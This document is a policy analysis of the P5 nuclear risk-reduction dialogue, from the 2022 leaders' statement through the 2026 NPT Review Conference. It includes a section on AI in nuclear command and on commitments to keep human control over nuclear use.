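The leaders reaffirm earlier statements that none of their nuclear weapons are aimed at each other or at any other state. This promise offers some protection against an accidental launch but very little against a deliberate one, because outsiders cannot check it and crews can enter new targets quickly. Each state also intends to strengthen its own safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, but the leaders do not propose any joint safeguards.

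The leaders stress the importance of preserving and complying with existing arms control agreements. They restate their duty under Article VI to negotiate in good faith but announce no new negotiations. As in 2010, they link progress on disarmament to a better security environment.

Finally, the leaders promise to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation and to prevent an arms race. SIPRI thought it was rather late to prevent one, since China was expanding its arsenal and the other four were modernising theirs. The leaders also resolve to pursue dialogue that acknowledges each other's "security interests and concerns". Moscow had an immediate use for this phrase, as Russia was about to hold talks on security guarantees with the United States and NATO. PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), a commentary from a Russian think tank, linked the promise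 of diplomacy to those talks.

Most of those who praised the affirmation also asked for more. The former American officials Moniz and Nunn (2022) called it an important foundation for new efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict, in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*. The Stockholm Initiative (2022) expected it to strengthen the NPT, a warmer response than its ministers had given to the Paris conference. Germany's government emphatically supported it but asked for concrete steps towards disarmament (German Federal Foreign Office, *The Federal Foreign Office on yesterday’s statement by the five permanent members*, 2022).

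SIPRI doubted that the 2022 statement would matter as much as the 1985 original, and its comparison is persuasive. In 1985 the two leaders had just opened nuclear negotiations, and their joint statement contained many concrete commitments. They signed a treaty two years later. The 2022 statement contains no practical proposals, and the five had no comparable negotiations under way. Andrey Baklitskiy, then a consultant to the PIR Center, defended the statement more modestly, arguing that it is banal for the five to say that nuclear war is bad, but that it would be worrying if they could not.

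### Proposals and results

| Proposal in the ELN-FRS paper | What the five did by January 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standing working group of senior officials | Announced a group of military and diplomatic experts, combined with the doctrine talks | Largely adopted |
| Programme of work leading to measures | Agreed to share ideas and explore measures | Not adopted |
| Hotlines and risk reduction centres | Listed existing bilateral arrangements and expressed interest in new opportunities | Nothing new |
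| Declaration against nuclear war | Issued one at leader level | Adopted |
| Declaration reducing the role of nuclear weapons, as an alternative | None | Not adopted |
| Regular exchanges with non-nuclear-weapon states | Declared themselves open to dialogue | Not adopted |

The five adopted the proposals that required no change to their forces or doctrines. The working group could still be valuable because the five need somewhere to negotiate the rest, but progress has been slow. Britain took over as chair in September 2025 and had convened two meetings by the end of that year. In its national report, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it mentions exchanges on doctrines, perceptions of risk and practical steps, but no agreed measure. Maitre writes in the European Leadership Network's 2026 collection that some of the five consider new measures impossible under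 current conditions.

### How much credit the consultations deserve

Hoell notes "with satisfaction" that the five adopted two ideas from the paper, the working group and the declaration, but both official texts came out before the paper. The European Leadership Network's *Impact case study*, written after the leaders' statement, still describes the paper as forthcoming. The ideas could still have influenced the five, because officials had heard them in the consultations well before publication, but other explanations are at least as good.

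The five say their commitment to the working group came out of the London conference of February 2020 as well as Paris. The consultations for the joint paper began only in June 2020, too late to influence what the five decided in London. The ELN is somewhat more likely than the FRS to have influenced that decision, since it had already worked on the process with King's College London during Britain's coordination. The consultations with the FRS may have helped shape the group that the five announced in December 2021.

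Two of the five had themselves pushed for the declaration. China had called for it for several years, and Russia said it had proposed a joint reaffirmation to President Donald Trump in 2018. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin affirmed the 1985 sentence on 16 June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so on 28 June. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov then said he hoped all five would follow. Zakharova later said that the five had drafted their statement on Russia's initiative. The events of 2021 largely support this claim, although Moscow had an interest in taking the credit.

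By the summer of 2021, only Britain and France had not yet agreed. According to the ELN, some of their diplomats thought the sentence too obvious to need repeating, while others feared that it would constrain nuclear policy. ELN members wrote privately to President Macron in December 2021, and its director, Adam Thomson, believes that this work with French decision-makers made "a real impact". But the Review Conference was only weeks away, and SIPRI names the wish to placate frustrated NPT members as one motive for the statement. Hwang, who read the text aloud in Geneva in January 2022, did not explain why France had agreed.

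The FRS's part in this is harder to trace. It did not sign the main public appeal, the European Leadership Network's *Les groupes de dirigeant·e·s appellent la Chine, la France, la Russie* of 2021, and the ELN describes the letter to Macron as the work of its own members. The ELN does credit the dialogue between officials and experts that it ran with the FRS, and quotes Hwang calling it "innovative". Hwang, a diplomat at the ministry that had engaged the FRS, made the remark at an FRS webinar. Through the dialogue, the FRS probably helped keep the attention of doubtful French officials on the declaration, but there is no direct evidence that it changed their minds.

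## What can the five still do since the invasion of Ukraine, including on AI?

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the leaders of the five had called avoiding war among them one of their foremost responsibilities. Official dialogue broke down. That summer two research organisations, the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), consulted the five states' disarmament diplomats in Geneva. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022) concludes that the five had split into two groups. On 1 August 2022, as the postponed Review Conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued their own pledge, which was similar to the leaders' January statement but strongly condemned Russia. China condemned the United States in its speech. Even so, diplomats from all five wanted to revive the talks when circumstances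 allowed.

The talks resumed at a lower level. Russia coordinated the process in 2023 and 2024, China followed, and Britain took over in September 2025, holding two meetings that year. Press releases collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies record working-level meetings under Russia in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July. China convened experts in Dubai on 4 December 2024 for what it called a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines. All five states attended the 2024 meetings, including the two chaired by Russia, even though the United States, Britain and France were helping Ukraine fight it. The Russian releases give the date and place of each meeting but almost no detail of the discussions.

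### Maitre's case for keeping the group alive

Maitre set out what France could do with this format in a commentary that the European Leadership Network published on 18 February 2026, two months before the next Review Conference. She argues that preserving the group and keeping communication open is in itself a confidence-building measure, a step that makes states less likely to misjudge one another. She also wants France and Britain to propose the risk reduction measures they consider most important, even though adoption is unlikely, because discussing them now may create interest and make agreement easier later. Most of the work has to stay confidential so that officials can speak openly, but she thinks the five can still brief other states on their progress to some extent. She also argues that France should not let its wish to preserve the dialogue stop it from criticising conduct that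 harms the treaty.

There is a precedent for making proposals early, as it took several years for all five to agree to the declaration against nuclear war. But a declaration demands little of the states that make it, and Russia's position has since hardened. *Messages from Moscow*, published in the newsletter strategicsimplicity (2026), analyses the national report that Russia submitted before the conference. Moscow believes risk reduction measures cannot deliver results in present conditions and will not pursue them through the group of five, though it will maintain existing notifications and communication lines. French and British proposals can therefore do little more than prepare for a time when Moscow changes its mind.

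Critics reply that talks without results weaken the NPT. The European Leadership Network itself warned in 2022 that many non-nuclear-weapon states would probably come to see risk reduction as a distraction from disarmament if the five failed to carry out concrete measures within the eleventh review cycle. That cycle ended in May 2026 with no new joint measure. In *ELN reflections* (Meier and Baldus 2026), a collection of staff comments from New York, Jana Baldus writes that for the NPT "'not failing' is too low a bar". She was writing about the conference, where delegates were relieved that it had not collapsed at the start, but her remark applies equally to the five's dialogue, which has achieved little beyond continuing.

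The objection is fair, but it is a weak argument for ending the meetings, since they require little and officials who know one another may be easier to reach in a crisis. The five's behaviour in New York should trouble Maitre more. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to strip the draft outcome document of specific commitments on the role and number of their weapons. Nothing in their account suggests that the P5 meetings served this purpose. But people who call the group a cartel have this kind of cooperation in mind, and briefings will not dispel their suspicion unless the five have something to report.

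### Hautecouverture's proposal on China

On the day Maitre's commentary appeared, Hautecouverture testified to the French parliament's foreign affairs committee. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he called arms control in its Cold War form a dead discipline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired on 5 February. He thought the expiry mattered less than the two governments' failure to begin ambitious new talks after 2011.

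Hautecouverture mainly recommended bringing China into the strategic dialogue. France and Britain have usually said they will take part once the larger nuclear powers have acted, but he no longer considers this sufficient. He suggested that the two countries launch an initiative with China, possibly within the NPT, and that Europeans invite China, Russia and the United States to a large conference. He thinks the United States is badly placed to draw China in. He admitted that people would call the idea unrealistic. He also insisted that a real strategic dialogue takes a long time and depends on tested personal relationships, which a single meeting cannot create.

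Maitre wants to preserve the forum, while Hautecouverture wants France and Britain to use it differently. Hautecouverture is therefore criticising French policy, which Maitre mostly avoids doing in articles on the five.

China may refuse whoever invites it. Serge Sur, a law professor who spoke at the same hearing, compared China to the France of earlier decades, which stayed out of arms control until it had developed its own weapons. At the Review Conference on 29 April, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo said China had "no interest" in the multilateral talks on strategic stability proposed by the United States, which he described as an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others. Since his complaint was about American motives, a European invitation might have had a slightly better chance. But France backed the American proposal. In a reply to its critics on 1 May, France (2026) said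 it had supported the idea within the P5 dialogue, and on 21 May it joined Britain and the United States in urging all five to take part.

Hautecouverture also told the committee that French, British and American transparency was real, that Russia's was doubtful, and that China had none. Twelve days later President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. France still submits a detailed national report to the NPT's members, but it will now find it harder to ask China for a warhead count.

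### How newer weapons create strategic risk

In a 2020 memo, the European Leadership Network asked the five to discuss missile defences, hypersonic glide vehicles, cyber operations and attacks on satellites, among other topics. Each can give a government a reason to use nuclear weapons earlier than it otherwise would.

Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, which missile defence can weaken. As Sur explained to the French deputies, a state that protects its whole territory may be tempted to strike first because it no longer fears a serious response. Even an imperfect shield might be enough if a first strike destroyed most of the enemy's missiles, since the defences would have to stop only the rest. A rival that expects this may build more missiles or, in a crisis, fire them before it loses them. This is one reason Russia and China object to American defences. Catherine Calothy, a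 deputy director at the French foreign ministry, told the same hearing that Washington plans to spend 175 billion dollars in three years on its "Golden Dome" shield.

Cyber operations create risk because spying and sabotage can look the same at first. An intruder in a command network may only be reading messages or may be preparing to shut the network down. A government that fears losing the ability to give orders has a motive to give them sooner. Calothy noted that the Americans themselves said a cyberattack on Venezuela's defences had made their strikes there easier. A nuclear-weapon state that found a similar intrusion could reasonably expect an attack to follow.

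Attacks on satellites have a similar effect, because a state that loses a warning satellite in a conventional war can no longer rule out a nuclear attack.

Hypersonic glide vehicles are hard to identify in time, and other missiles can be just as ambiguous. Hautecouverture cited Russia's Oreshnik, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Russia has fired it twice at Ukraine without a clear doctrine for its use. He thought such ambiguity might eventually lead governments to negotiate new limits.

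AI can add to all these problems. In nuclear command, it can sort sensor data much faster than analysts. According to a policy brief by the European Leadership Network (2025), cautious use could improve intelligence and awareness of what is happening, but the risks are grave because AI systems can be unreliable, opaque, open to cyberattack and out of line with human values. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers must train a warning system on tests and simulations, and it may give a wrong assessment with high confidence when an event resembles neither. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could doubt a particular warning system, but an officer with minutes to act on one assessment merged from many sensors would find it harder to see which part had failed.

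AI also matters outside the command centre. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, consider its effect on second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. If software could find mobile launchers or submarines by searching sensor data, their owner would have the same reason to fire early as a state facing a missile shield. An owner who wrongly believed the software worked well would have the same reason.

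### Keeping a human in control

The most widely supported remedy is a promise that people will always control decisions on nuclear use, often called keeping a "human in the loop". In a 2022 working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to such decisions (quoted in SIPRI, 2025). Governments repeated much of this wording in September 2024 at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The text is not binding, and China attended the summit but did not sign it, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). But two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in a joint declaration. Experts at a GCSP roundtable welcomed the declaration that December.

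Russia was the last of the five to make such a statement, writing in its 2026 report that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the field of nuclear weapons. The newsletter strategicsimplicity said this appeared to be the first Russian statement of its kind and expressed hope that the subject could now become an area of agreement in New York.

At first this seemed possible. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the conference, included effective human control of nuclear weapons "at all times" in his first draft of the outcome document. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many delegations supported this language, and that several wanted a more explicit duty for nuclear-weapon states to keep human control over decisions on use. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned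 Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters of some version of the language.

Viet kept the commitment in his second revision, along with a call to reduce the risks from AI. He removed both from the third, circulated on 21 May. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) reports that only a reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" took their place. The final text of 22 May restored neither the commitment nor the call. Viet had by then also dropped wording on interference with command systems and on the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

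Russia had objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary. Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to save the issue as a bargaining chip. But they name only Russia as an objector, and the other four had already accepted the principle. All five had, however, opposed a Mexican resolution on the same subject at the UN General Assembly in autumn 2025, according to strategicsimplicity. A simpler explanation is that the five accept human control as their own policy but do not want it to become an obligation to other states.

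The promise would usefully rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but it would not guarantee that the person in charge understands the machine's output. An officer who recommends a strike because of a false alarm would still count as a human in the loop. For this reason, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* stresses the loss of effective control. Other governments also cannot inspect the software.

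A joint statement by the five would still be one of the easier steps, since each has already affirmed the principle in some form. Russia might accept a text that the five drafted themselves more readily than one written with 186 other states, but even this is uncertain because Russia refuses to work on risk reduction within the group.

### The FRS and proposals on AI

The more specific proposals on AI come from other organisations. A European Leadership Network report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), asks nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. It also recommends that academics and other non-officials discuss practical ways to ensure human oversight. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, proposes that the five make joint political declarations as the basis for a wider agreement,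 with principles on transparency and explainability as well as human control. A moratorium would go further than a promise of human control because it could also cover software that only advises. But the five would first have to agree on which models are high-risk, which could be slow, since they took years to agree on a glossary.

In a bibliography, Ifri names the FRS's deterrence bulletin and its own studies as main sources of French writing on the subject. Hautecouverture's testimony was more sceptical than the ELN's warnings. He said that no autonomous strategic system exists today and that the question of autonomy dates to the 1970s and 1980s. He added that French and British weapons engineers almost viscerally distrust putting autonomous technology into nuclear systems, because it could damage the credibility of the deterrent.

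This is reassuring about a machine that fires on its own, but less so about AI that filters intelligence before an officer or a president sees it, since nobody would call such software an autonomous weapon. The caution of French and British engineers is also little evidence about the other three states. At the same hearing, in an answer about autonomous weapons in general, Calothy said the French government wants a human always to make the final decision.

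The Young Professionals Network could take up the technical side, since its members do not negotiate for their governments. Britain writes in its national report that the network generates new ideas but does not name any. Maitre values it mainly as a way to advance ideas and train people who may negotiate arms control in future decades.

### Three readings of the conference in New York

The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as the previous two had. The United States insisted on a passage saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, Iran refused to be singled out, and Viet decided not to put his text to the delegates. Maitre had predicted in February that a final document would probably be impossible. In the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (11 June 2026), she argues that the conference should not be judged by the lack of one.

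Other things worry Maitre more. Delegations were smaller and less senior than usual, and only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. The United States argued that the NPT is primarily a non-proliferation treaty, while many non-aligned states treat disarmament as more urgent. She would accept a difference of emphasis, but thinks opposite views of the treaty's purpose make it hard to win states' support for it. She also believes that Moscow and Washington no longer share an interest in non-proliferation that they once put above their rivalry. Russia shielded North Korea and sided with Iran on most issues, while the United States chose force over diplomacy with Iran, in what she calls an unprovoked intervention.

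She sees hope in the constructive discussion and broad support on several subjects, including human control over nuclear weapons and a stronger dialogue on risk reduction among the five. This is accurate for the conference as a whole, but most of the states that spoke up for human control had no nuclear weapons, and the wording was dropped. The text on risk reduction also became weaker. In his second revision, Viet urged the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and agreements to exchange notifications and data. Elbahtimy shows that in the third he asked them only to "explore voluntary measures".

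Maitre sees most non-nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept a text that neglected their priorities as a sign of commitment. Sethi and Samudra, writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, emphasise how much the nuclear-weapon states removed from the same text. They object that concern about "any use" of nuclear weapons became concern about "nuclear war", which could imply that a limited use is tolerable. They also criticise the replacement of nuclear risk reduction with strategic risk reduction, which France promotes. The New Agenda Coalition warned that this change "opened the door for more conditionalities". Sethi and Samudra argue that non-proliferation cannot last if the five keep weakening their own commitments.

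Horovitz and Schneider (2026) take a view closer to Maitre's in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, an analysis from the German institute SWP. They consider the review format wholly dysfunctional but the treaty resilient, because almost every government still wants to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. They do fear that Russia and China will increasingly use their arsenals to shield territorial expansion, and that American security guarantees will lose credibility.

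The main disagreement is over why states without nuclear weapons stay in the NPT. If they stay because of the promise of disarmament, each weakened draft brings the treaty closer to failure. Horovitz and Schneider have the better evidence for the near term. The governments now debating nuclear options are mostly American allies who feel threatened by Russia or China, not the states that complain loudest about the treaty's inequality. The P5 talks are therefore more useful for preventing a war over Ukraine or Taiwan than for rescuing a Review Conference, and meetings on doctrine will do little for the treaty while one of the five uses nuclear threats to cover an invasion.
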